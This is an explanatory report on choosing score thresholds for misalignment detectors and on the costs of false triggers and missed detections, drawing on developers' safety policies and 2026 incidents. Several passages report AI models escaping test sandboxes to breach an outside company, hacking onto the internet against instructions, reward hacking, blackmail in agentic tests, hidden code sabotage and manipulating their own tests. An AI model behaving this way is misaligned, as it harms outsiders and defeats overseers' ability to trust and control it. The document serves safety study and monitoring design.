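# Setting Thresholds for Misalignment Detectors When False Triggers and Missed Detections Cost Different Amounts

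## Detectors, thresholds and the commitments they could trigger

An AI model is misaligned when it has goals or habits that conflict with what its developer intended. A misalignment detector is any measurement that gives evidence for or against misalignment. Some detectors examine the text a model writes, and others examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The main concern here is activation detectors, because a model whose text conceals its goals may still have traces of them in its activations. Both kinds of detector produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold, which is how high the score has to be before anyone acts on it.

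A developer could publicly promise to investigate, pause or withdraw any model that scores above the threshold. A low threshold will trigger the promise for models with nothing wrong with them, and a high one will let misaligned models through. Much of the vocabulary below comes from radar engineering and medical screening, which involve the same choice.

### From activations to a score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these vectors to score the text for some property, such as deception.

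Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the procedure as Google DeepMind applies it to its own models. They start from texts with known labels, in their case prompts that do or do not seek help with a cyberattack. They run each text through the model, save the vectors from one layer near the middle, and fit a set of weights w that separates the two groups. In the simplest design, a linear probe, a text of n tokens with activation vectors x₁ to xₙ gets the score

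f = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Each product w·x measures how far one token's vector points in the direction w. Averaging these products gives a single score for the text. A constant and a squashing function then bring that score into the range from 0 to 1, and the probe outputs "yes" if the result exceeds the threshold, τ.

If only a handful of tokens in a very long text carry the signal, averaging dilutes it almost to nothing. Kramár and colleagues therefore tried designs that use only the highest token score, or the highest average within a sliding window of ten tokens. But the longer the text, the more likely the maximum is to be high by chance.

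A detector's score between 0 and 1 is at best a probability for the mixture of examples in its training data. If half of those examples were positive, a score of 0.9 is based on a 50% rate of positives, and the rate may be very different among the models that a developer wants to judge.

To get feature activations, researchers first break a model's activations into many components without specifying what to look for. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few parts. They then inspect the inputs on which a component is most active and give it a name, such as "deception" or "this is a test". The feature activation is how strongly that component is active on a given input. A probe learns its direction from labels, so it can pick up on other differences between the two sets of examples, such as topic or style. The doubtful step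 with a feature, whose direction comes from the structure of the activations, is the name, since a "deception" component might respond to novels about liars as readily as to lying. Both methods produce a number for each token, and thresholds are calculated the same way for both.

### From a score to a trigger

A trigger is the event that a detector's score exceeds the threshold written into a commitment. Four outcomes are possible.

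| | Model is misaligned | Model is not misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold | Correct trigger (true positive) | False trigger (false positive) |
| Score at or below the threshold | Missed detection (false negative) | Correct non-trigger (true negative) |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of misaligned cases on which the detector triggers. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-misaligned cases on which it triggers. Each rate uses only one column of the table, so neither depends on how common misalignment is.

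A made-up detector will serve as the running example. Its scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The mean is 0 for models that are not misaligned and 2 for models that are. At a threshold of 2 the FPR is 2.3% and the TPR is 50%, since half of the misaligned models score above their own mean. Moving the threshold changes both rates together:

| Threshold | FPR | TPR | Likelihood ratio of a score exactly at the threshold |
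|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97.7% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 1 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 15.9% | 55 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR across all possible thresholds. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Here the AUROC is about 0.92, yet at an FPR of 2.3% the detector misses half of misaligned models. AUROC measures how well the detector ranks cases, not how it performs at any one threshold, so a developer cannot use it to predict how a particular commitment will behave.

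The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a given score is for a misaligned model than for one that is not. In the running example, dividing one normal density by the other gives a likelihood ratio of exp(2s − 2) for a score s. The ratio is 1 at a score of 1, halfway between the two means, so that score is not evidence for either hypothesis.

Likelihood ratios matter because they connect two probabilities that people often confuse with the FPR. The prior, π, is the probability that the model is misaligned before anyone reads the detector. The posterior is that probability given the detector's output. Bayes' rule links them through odds:

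posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose for illustration that π is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. A misaligned model is 22 times as likely as an aligned one to cause a trigger at threshold 2 (50% divided by 2.3%), so a trigger changes the odds to 22 to 99 and the posterior is about 18%. More than four in five triggers would then be false, even though the FPR is only 2.3%. The exact score is more informative than the trigger alone. A score of 3 would raise the posterior to about 36%, and a score barely above 2 to only 7%.

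### If-then commitments

Commitments triggered by a detector have a precedent in if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped with the early development of the idea in 2023, described it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. In Karnofsky's main example, the "tripwire capability" is the ability to coach a malicious person through making a chemical or biological weapon, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of success. A developer whose model had this capability could deploy the model only where determined users would reliably fail to extract such advice, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

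The idea appeals to Karnofsky partly because the parties have to agree on so little. People who expect the capability soon can sign up expecting protections soon, and people who think it is decades away can sign up because they expect the promise to require little beyond running the tests.

Capability tests can also be wrong. A model may fail because the testers prompted it badly, or succeed because it had memorised similar problems. Karnofsky proposes a buffer for tests that only approximate the real task, so that the developer acts when results suggest the model is near the tripwire, before it has plainly crossed it.

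Much of this is harder when the trigger is evidence of misalignment rather than a dangerous capability. A model can demonstrate a capability by exercising it, and Karnofsky could describe a clear, if impractical, ideal experiment that would settle the matter, in which novices are given the model and the equipment to see how many succeed. An equivalent experiment is difficult to describe for a disposition that a model may have reason to hide. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not guarantee that the company will always meet its own recommended standard on misalignment, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". The "if" in a commitment about misalignment therefore has to be a statement about evidence, which can be misleading.

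The buffer also works differently for a detector. Capabilities have tended to grow from one generation of models to the next, so an easy test can give warning before a model passes a hard one. The nearest equivalent for a detector is a lower threshold. In the running example, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 raises the TPR from 50% to 84%, but the commitment then triggers on 16% of the models that are not misaligned.

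The bargain between worried and unworried parties is probably weakened most. Someone certain that no current model is misaligned would still expect a threshold of 2 to trigger on about one model in 44, and would regard every trigger as false. How much that person minds will depend on the promised response, since withdrawing a product is far more disruptive than a week of investigation.

### The alarm unit

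The alarm unit is what counts as one case in an error rate: a token, a transcript, a task or a whole model. Detectors mostly score tokens and transcripts, but a commitment to pause or withdraw applies to a whole model. Error rates can differ enormously between units, so a rate for one unit can't be used for another.

A commitment might fire if any one of 100 transcripts from a model scores above 2 on a detector with the running example's score distributions. If the scores are independent, a model that is not misaligned has about a 90% chance of triggering it. To bring the false trigger rate for the whole model back down to 2.3%, the threshold has to rise to about 3.5, where the detector catches fewer than 7% of individual misaligned transcripts. Transcripts from one model resemble each other, so real figures would differ, but the effect would be in the same direction.

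Whether a threshold of 3.5 is still useful depends on how widely misalignment spreads across a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, distinguishes coherent misalignment, which is active during most of what a model does, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only on certain inputs. If a model is coherently misaligned and all 100 transcripts carry the signal, at least one will almost surely cross 3.5. If only one transcript carries it, the chance of a trigger is about 9%, not far above the 2.3% for a harmless model. In one Anthropic exercise, researchers trained a model to insert flaws into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit did not detect this context-dependent misalignment, although its monitoring did flag the harmful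 behaviour.

Published results often mix units. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reads other models' reasoning text, flagged all three deliberately misaligned models it was tested on, 96% of conversations selected for stealth, 72% of single synthetic completions and 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic. The last figure is a share of traffic, so it does not measure how many models are misaligned, and a flag alone is not grounds for withdrawing a model. Anthropic passes the flags through further filters, and researchers then read about 50 of the remaining records a week.

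In the running example, the alarm unit is the whole model. Each model receives one score, and an FPR of 2.3% means that 2.3% of non-misaligned models trigger the alarm.

### Internal evidence in developers' current frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, contains no numerical trigger based on a model's internals, though it uses numbers elsewhere, such as in its test for a doubling of the pace of AI progress. For AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge, the policy recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic also plans alignment assessments for when AI could automate research, and these would include interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

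Anthropic has moved away from fixed triggers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy, in 2023, defined capability levels and committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next one. In October 2024 the company replaced its prespecified evaluations with a reasoned case for each model, arguing that predefined tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative". Those are the two errors in the table above, and Anthropic responded to them by relying more on judgment instead of setting a better threshold. The policy's remaining promises to delay development depend largely on what competitors have built and how safely.

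According to Karnofsky, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also based their 2024 frameworks on capabilities. OpenAI graded models from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk and ruled out deploying any model that still scored above "medium" after mitigation. Google DeepMind defined critical capability levels and decided case by case which mitigations each one required. Both companies have since revised their frameworks, so the 2024 texts don't show whether the current ones contain a numerical trigger of the kind discussed here. Google DeepMind already uses activation probes in its commercial model, Gemini, following the work of Kramár and colleagues. But those probes monitor for misuse by users who want help with cyberattacks, not for misalignment in the model, and a trigger leads to a mitigation for one request.

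In the Mythos Preview assessment, from April 2026, Anthropic used internal evidence mainly to check behavioural tests. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so Anthropic suppressed internal representations associated with awareness of being tested and ran the evaluations again. Some bad behaviour rose modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, while the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Anthropic took this as some evidence against misalignment that appears only when a situation seems real. It acknowledged that it had no direct evidence that the method would reliably reveal such misalignment, and that it had not used the method in its most realistic tests. It relied more on records of the model's real use inside the company. The other internal evidence was mainly background, with a limited amount of interpretability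 work on recent models providing further reassurance.

None of this produced a score for the whole model that the company compared with a threshold. The company gave its conclusions in words, describing the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also gives its conclusions in words, and one of its main claims is that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely".

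The response is also a matter of judgment. When monitoring finds strange behaviour, Anthropic has its staff weigh "a variety of factors" to decide how much effort to put into investigating it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well its developers can see inside it and partly on whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back "when something looks wrong". Anthropic, which he runs, had just delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though he said no incident had prompted the delay (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

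## What a false trigger costs and what a missed detection costs

To judge whether a threshold is too low or too high, a developer has to compare the costs of the two errors. Each cost is the difference between acting and not acting on the same model. C_F, the cost of a false trigger, is what it costs to respond to a harmless model, compared with leaving that model alone. C_M, the cost of a missed detection, is how much worse things turn out when nobody responds to a misaligned model than when somebody does. Both break down into parts:

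C_F = I + D + P + K

C_M = aH − R

In the first line, I is the cost of investigating, D the cost of delaying or pausing the model, P the market position lost to competitors, and K the credibility that later alarms lose. In the second, H is the expected harm from the misaligned model if nobody responds, a is the share of that harm the response would prevent, and R is the cost of the response. R is much like C_F without K, because a justified alarm doesn't give people a reason to distrust later ones.

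### Investigation and delay

Investigating an alert mostly takes staff time. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has new monitoring tools designed to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying model activity. If the teams can't resolve the alert in that window, the activity pauses automatically. A false alarm therefore wastes almost nothing if the teams can dismiss it in two minutes, but if they need two hours, it also interrupts the model's work.

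A trigger on a whole model raises a much bigger question than those alarms, which concern single pieces of activity. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A month later, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was still working out why, partly by rerunning the models in altered environments and inspecting their internal states. Those investigators had known misbehaviour to explain, whereas investigators of a false trigger are looking for a problem that doesn't exist, and their search lasts until someone decides they have looked hard enough. If 20 researchers who each cost $10,000 a week search for four weeks, the investigation costs $800,000.

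Delay usually costs far more, and it can last weeks. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The company said it had used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring, according to a statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many workloads for Astra, OpenAI's most advanced series of models, also stayed on hold for longer, until the company could move them to more secure systems.

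Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train, for several weeks after the July incidents. It had taken smaller steps earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the assigned task. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month and, during that time, flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments.

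OpenAI went further in late September, when it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). OpenAI said the model had fallen short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it described its own work to users. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months after the cancellation (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*). Since OpenAI had planned the earlier model for October, customers got a new Astra between two and a half and seven weeks late.

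The companies made these decisions in response to incidents and to their models' behaviour in tests and training, not to probe scores. The misbehaviour was real, so these cases show what a response costs but are only a proxy for C_F, the cost of a false trigger. Responding to a false trigger could cost less, because there is nothing to repair. It could also cost more if the response were automatic. OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to pause and when, and kept much of their other work going, whereas an automatic commitment might halt a model the week before its launch.

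Pausing a model that helps write its developer's code can slow the developer's own work, even if no customer has ever used the model. For example, OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model that its staff were using, after the model had, among other things, hacked its way onto the internet and posted benchmark results publicly against instructions. An OpenAI employee known as Roon wrote that the withdrawal came "at expense to internal acceleration" (Transformer, *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*).

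### Lost revenue and lost position

When an AI company delays a new model, its existing models keep selling, so the delay costs only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in. Dividing the company's annualised revenue by 52 therefore overstates the cost of a week's delay. News reports often give annualised revenue, which is typically a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If that figure is $52 billion, the company takes in $1 billion a week. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, each week of delay forgoes $100 million. If serving the extra demand would have used up 40% of that, the lost profit is $60 million. Some customers will also buy later instead of not at all, which reduces the loss. The company would lose the full $1 billion a week in revenue if it had to withdraw every model it sells.

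The loss is larger if one delay pushes back every later release. Suppose revenue is on course to double within a year, entirely because of new models, and every release is two weeks late. The company would lose about $2 billion of revenue over the year, which happens to match what the simple division gives for two weeks. Holding back a finished model is less likely to delay later releases than stopping research on the next one.

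Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmark results into a single capabilities index, provides a rough gauge of lost position. It found that a lead on this index lasted a median of about seven weeks. A two-week pause would use up more than a quarter of such a lead, and Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model would use up most of it.

The comparison assumes that the developer is in the lead and that a week's pause delays its next model by a full week. A lead on an index also differs from market share, since customers who have built products on one company's models won't switch every seven weeks. Short leads also make a pause less worrying, because a developer that loses first place may soon get another chance at it. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it said the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of multistep professional work. That is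 OpenAI's own claim, but it doesn't suggest that shelving a release had left the company unable to compete. Developers also lose less ground when their pauses overlap, as some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in the summer of 2026.

### Lost credibility

People who have chased several false alarms may be slower to act on a real one. The cost of this can be written as

K = (fall in the chance that people act on a later correct trigger) × (chance of such a trigger) × C_M

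Suppose one false trigger makes people 5 percentage points less likely to act next time, and there is a 10% chance that a later model will be misaligned and cause a correct trigger. K is then 0.5% of C_M. Since K is part of C_F, C_M can't be more than 200 times C_F in this example, however large the harm. Anyone who wants a very low threshold because the harm would be enormous therefore also needs to count the chance that false triggers will lead people to ignore a correct one.

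The 5 points are invented, and there is little evidence about the real figure. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed flags from its automated monitors as false positives, which kept flawed training environments in use longer than they should have been. Earlier false alarms may have made the reviewers sceptical, or the reviewers may have had too much to do, since by spring 2026 problems were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make a larger share of the flags correct. Of these two measures, the second would reduce K.

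### What a response averts

Because C_M counts only the harm that a response averts, a huge potential harm does not by itself make a missed detection expensive. Take a misaligned model that would do $100 billion of harm and a response that costs $1 billion:

| Share of harm the response averts | C_M |
|---|---|
| 50% | $49 billion |
| 10% | $9 billion |
| 2% | $1 billion |
| 1% | 0 |
| 0% | −$1 billion |

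If the harm were $10 trillion instead, the bottom row would still be −$1 billion. A negative C_M means the response does more damage than good even when the model is certainly misaligned, so no threshold could justify it and the developer needs a different response.

A response that comes too late or applies to the wrong activity may avert little harm. The public never had access to the models behind the two OpenAI incidents that Transformer describes, so a promise to delay public release would have prevented neither. Similarly, Anthropic says it was not aware of the level of risk Mythos Preview posed when it first deployed the model internally. To prevent harms like these, developers have to check the detector before staff start using the model, and the response has to restrict internal use.

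A pause also prevents little harm if it ends before anyone has found and fixed the cause. Anthropic spent several months developing its remedy for agentic blackmail, in which Claude models acting as autonomous agents resorted to blackmail in tests. If a model with a similar fault resumes work unchanged after a two-week pause, the pause has only postponed most of the harm. The February rollback was probably more worthwhile. It lost three days of training, and Anthropic could restart from a copy of the model saved before it learned the behaviour, with environments changed to keep it from learning the behaviour again. But the company later said it had reduced the effects of reward hacking in that model without eliminating them.

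### Observed harm and catastrophic harm

The clearest observed case of harm to an outsider is the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual guardrails. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and content, where they found answers to the test. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reported in November 2026 that intrusions of this kind had occurred at several companies since July, without significant consequences so far.

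An expensive response would be hard to justify if it could avert only that breach. Suppose Hugging Face spent $20 million investigating and repairing its systems, and a two-week pause in training would have cost OpenAI $100 million. C_M for the pause would then be −$80 million, even if the pause had averted the breach completely. Better isolation of the test environment might have averted it for much less.

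The stronger argument for an expensive response is that the same disposition could cause worse harm elsewhere. Anthropic tested this idea by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside infrastructure. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and to give advice on building bioweapons if that would satisfy a grader. Versions without this training misbehaved less. The experiment suggests that correcting one fault in training could avert several kinds of harm, from minor intrusions to much worse. But another language model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment doesn't show how often the harms would occur in practice or how large they would be.

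Cost estimates become far less certain when they include catastrophe. Anthropic's risk assessment of Mythos Preview prioritized scenarios in which a model's actions greatly increase the likelihood of later major harms from more powerful AI, such as by raising the likelihood of a "transformative global catastrophe" by at least 50% in relative terms.

Turning that into a figure for H takes two more numbers, and nobody can measure either. The first is the starting probability of the catastrophe. If it is 0.1%, an increase of half adds 0.05 percentage points, and if it is 10%, the same increase adds 5 points. The second is how bad the catastrophe would be. Losing a year of world output would cost very roughly $100 trillion, and losing a century of it $10,000 trillion. Multiplying the smaller increase by the smaller loss gives an H of $50 billion. Multiplying the larger increase by the larger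 loss gives $500 trillion, 10,000 times as much. Both results assume that the misaligned model would do what the scenario describes.

The share of harm averted adds further uncertainty. Suppose a response costs $1 billion whether or not the model is misaligned, with no credibility cost. If the response averts 1% of the smaller harm, C_M is −$0.5 billion. If it averts half of the larger harm, C_M is about $250 trillion, or 250,000 times C_F. Including the credibility cost from the earlier example would keep the ratio below 200, but that limit also depends on two invented numbers.

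A developer that states a single ratio of C_M to C_F is therefore choosing one point in a very wide range, and the threshold that minimises expected cost depends on that choice. The developer can at least publish the starting probability, the size of the loss and the share of it averted separately, so that critics can see which one affects the ratio most.

### The developer's costs and society's costs

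Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer it was as if a new aeroplane had crashed on a test flight and hit people who weren't even passengers. When outsiders bear most of the harm, a developer that counts only its own losses will set C_M lower than society would.

Suppose a response would avert $10 billion of harm, 10% of which the developer would have borne. The response costs $200 million in investigation and delay and moves $300 million of business to competitors. For simplicity, these costs are the same whether or not the model is misaligned.

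| | Developer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| C_F | $0.5 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Harm averted | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| C_M | $0.5 billion | $9.8 billion |
| C_M ÷ C_F | 1 | 49 |

Society's column excludes the business lost to competitors because the competitors gain it. If the developer bore less than 5% of the harm, its C_M would be negative, and it would lose money by responding even to a model it knew to be misaligned.

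The gap isn't always this wide. Delaying a model deprives its users of benefits that never appear in the developer's accounts, which raises society's C_F. If customers move to a less careful competitor, that may also create new risks. And developers bear some of the cost of harming others. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, had to pause their own work after the summer's incidents.

The law in force in mid-2026 did little to close the gap. California's SB 53 required developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but set no minimum standard for how well they did it. According to Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, the Hugging Face breach would seemingly not have been reportable under that law or the newer ones in New York and Illinois. OpenAI disclosed the incident with the posted benchmark results at least ten weeks after it happened. Outsiders who learn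 of incidents late, or never, can't easily check a developer's estimate of the harm.

### How competition raises the cost of a false trigger

In the WBOI interview *OpenAI stops training latest models, citing safety concerns*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner said that every leading developer says it wants to build AI the right way. She questioned whether a developer with a competitor close behind would think about the risks as the public would want. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) also named market pressure as one factor in how long the pauses would last.

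Investors add to the pressure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, and that eleven days later Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models. Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts this only in part and says that at other times the company has not done the right thing.

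Anthropic's policy shows how competition can change a commitment to pause. Anthropic later said that the promise to pause in its early versions, up to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), applied regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.0 replaced that promise in February 2026. The current terms, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), apply mainly to "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost or which come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

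| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will very soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its overall risk reduction at least matches theirs |
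| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has a highly capable model and weak safeguards | No delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |

The promises to delay apply where a false trigger would set a developer back least against its competitors. A developer with a clear lead can lose some weeks and still be first. If all its competitors are careful, they bear the burden of similar precautions. P is highest in the last row, where Anthropic argues that a pause would also achieve less, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In the formulas, competition raises C_F and lowers a. The same detector score could therefore justify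 a pause in one competitive situation but not in another, and a commitment that names only a threshold doesn't account for this difference.

But every developer can make the same argument, and each may think of itself as the responsible one. If they all act on it, nobody pauses, even when each would prefer that everyone did. The policy's one safeguard against overusing the argument is that Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report when the risks that competitors pose anyway play a major role in a decision to go ahead. Otherwise, the report needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

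Later revisions have changed these terms only slightly. Version 3.1 states more clearly that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it. Version 3.4 specifies that the acceleration test is met only if AI progress speeds up overall. If AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, this test would not trigger the promises to delay.

A coordinated pause would remove much of P, since every developer would lose the same weeks, but the costs of investigation and delay would remain. In August 2026 Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace as soon as possible. Without such coordination, a developer also has a reason to avoid setting off a trigger with severe consequences. According to GovAI, Anthropic justified rewriting its policy partly on the grounds that the old version attached such severe consequences to higher capability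 thresholds that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them. A promise to withdraw any model that scores above a threshold would similarly give a developer an incentive to run the detector less often or dispute the result.

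## The threshold that minimises expected cost

Given a prior and the two costs, a developer can calculate the threshold with the lowest expected cost. The developer should respond whenever responding has a lower expected cost than doing nothing. The costs come from estimates like those above, but the prior has to come from elsewhere.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose that, after reading the detector, the developer puts the probability of misalignment at p. If it responds, it loses C_F should the model turn out to be harmless, which has probability 1 − p. If it does nothing, it loses C_M should the model turn out to be misaligned, which has probability p. Responding is cheaper when

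(1 − p) × C_F < p × C_M

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (C_F + C_M) > C_F, so the developer should respond when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If both errors cost the same, the cutoff is 50%. If a missed detection costs 50 times as much as a false trigger, the cutoff is 1/51, or about 2%.

A commitment also needs a cutoff on the score. Dividing both sides of the first inequality by (1 − p) × C_M turns it into a condition on the posterior odds, which must exceed C_F/C_M. By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the prior odds, π/(1 − π), times the likelihood ratio. The developer should therefore respond when

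likelihood ratio > (1 − π)C_F / (πC_M)

The posterior cutoff depends only on the costs. The prior determines how strong the evidence has to be to reach it.

The usual reference for the rule in machine learning is Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, but *Removable Defects* (2026) traces the idea to work by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) proves the rule similarly for medical treatment and describes it as a standard result in Bayesian decision theory. Elkan starts with four costs, one for each combination of decision and truth, and shows that the decision depends on them only through the posterior cutoff. He also requires a wrong decision to cost more than the right one, so here C_F and C_M must both be positive. The formula therefore doesn't cover the earlier cases in which C_M was negative.

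Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines. In his example, a dataset of German loan applicants, the cost table assigns a bank a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer, 5 for lending to a bad one and 0 for either correct decision. The two kinds of refusal therefore have different costs, even though a refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not the customer would have repaid. The table still gives the right cutoff, which depends only on the difference in cost between the two decisions for each type of customer, but its totals don't match the bank's accounts. C_F and C_M have the same limitation, so the expected costs below measure how much worse a policy does than a developer who always knows the truth, and they leave out harm that no response could have averted.

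A single cutoff on the score is the best policy only if higher scores always mean higher likelihood ratios. That holds in the running example because the scores of misaligned and harmless models have the same spread. If the misaligned models' scores were twice as spread out, a score of −4 would be about 17 times as likely from a misaligned model as from a harmless one, and the developer would need to respond to very low scores as well as high ones. Some misaligned models could score that low if they suppressed the activity that the detector measures.

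### The rule as a slope on the ROC curve

The average cost per model at any threshold is

E = (1 − π) × FPR × C_F + π × (1 − TPR) × C_M

The first term is the cost of false triggers, and the second is the cost of missed detections. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020) minimise the same sum in *Imbalanced classification*, their review of methods for data in which one class is rare.

On a plot of TPR against FPR, points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with slope (1 − π)C_F/(πC_M), and lines nearer the top left corner have lower expected cost. The best threshold is where the ROC curve just touches the lowest-cost line it can reach, and there the curve and the line have the same slope. An appendix from the National Academies explains that this matches the earlier rule because the slope of the ROC curve at a threshold is the likelihood ratio, the height of one score distribution divided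 by the height of the other. *CAD optimal operating point*, a guide to computer-aided diagnosis, credits the slope rule to a 1978 paper by C. E. Metz.

If the line's slope is 2, lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point of FPR adds more than 2 points of TPR. ROC curves like the one in the running example are steep at the left and flatten towards the right, so the gains shrink as the threshold falls. A higher prior or a higher cost per miss makes the line flatter and moves the best point to the right, where the detector triggers more often.

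### A worked example

Take the running example with π = 1%, C_F = 1 and C_M = 50. The posterior cutoff is 1/51, or 1.96%, and the likelihood ratio has to exceed 0.99 × 1 / (0.01 × 50) = 1.98. Since the likelihood ratio for a score s is exp(2s − 2), the score threshold is 1 + ln(1.98)/2, or 1.34. At that threshold the FPR is 9.0% and the TPR is 74%, so the expected cost is

0.99 × 0.090 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.255 × 50 ≈ 0.22

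Never responding would cost 0.01 × 50 = 0.50 per model, and always responding would cost 0.99. Using the detector therefore costs less than half as much as never responding, which is the better of the two policies without it.

The same calculation for other cost ratios, with the prior still at 1% and C_F at 1, gives:

| C_M ÷ C_F | Posterior cutoff | Score threshold | FPR | TPR | Expected cost | Cheapest policy without a detector |
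|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.30 | 0.05% | 9.7% | 0.0095 | Never respond: 0.01 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 2.15 | 1.6% | 44% | 0.07 | Never respond: 0.10 |
| 50 | 1.96% | 1.34 | 9.0% | 74% | 0.22 | Never respond: 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.50% | 0.65 | 26% | 91% | 0.43 | Always respond: 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | −0.16 | 56% | 98% | 0.71 | Always respond: 0.99 |

The earlier comparison of a developer's costs with society's gave a ratio of 1 for the developer and 49 for society. With this detector and prior, a developer would catch about a tenth of misaligned models if it counted only its own costs, and about three quarters if it counted society's.

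### Why most triggers are false under the best rule

With a cost ratio of 50, only about 7.7% of triggers are correct. If the developer runs the detector on 10,000 models, of which 100 are misaligned, it triggers on about 74 of the misaligned models and about 890 of the 9,900 harmless ones. If each false trigger costs 1 unit, the false triggers cost about 890 units, but the correct ones save about 3,700.

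Raising the threshold to 2 would increase the share of correct triggers to 18%, but it would also raise the total cost from about 2,170 to 2,730. It would prevent about 665 false triggers, saving 665, but miss about 24 more misaligned models, which would add roughly 1,200 at 50 each.

The 7.7% is an average over all triggers, including those with very high scores. A model exactly at the threshold has a 1.96% chance of being misaligned. Among 51 such models, 50 would be harmless and one would be misaligned, so responding to all of them would cost 50, the same as ignoring them all. Above the threshold, responding has the lower expected cost. Elkan gives the example of a card company, which can be right to refuse a large transaction that is probably legitimate.

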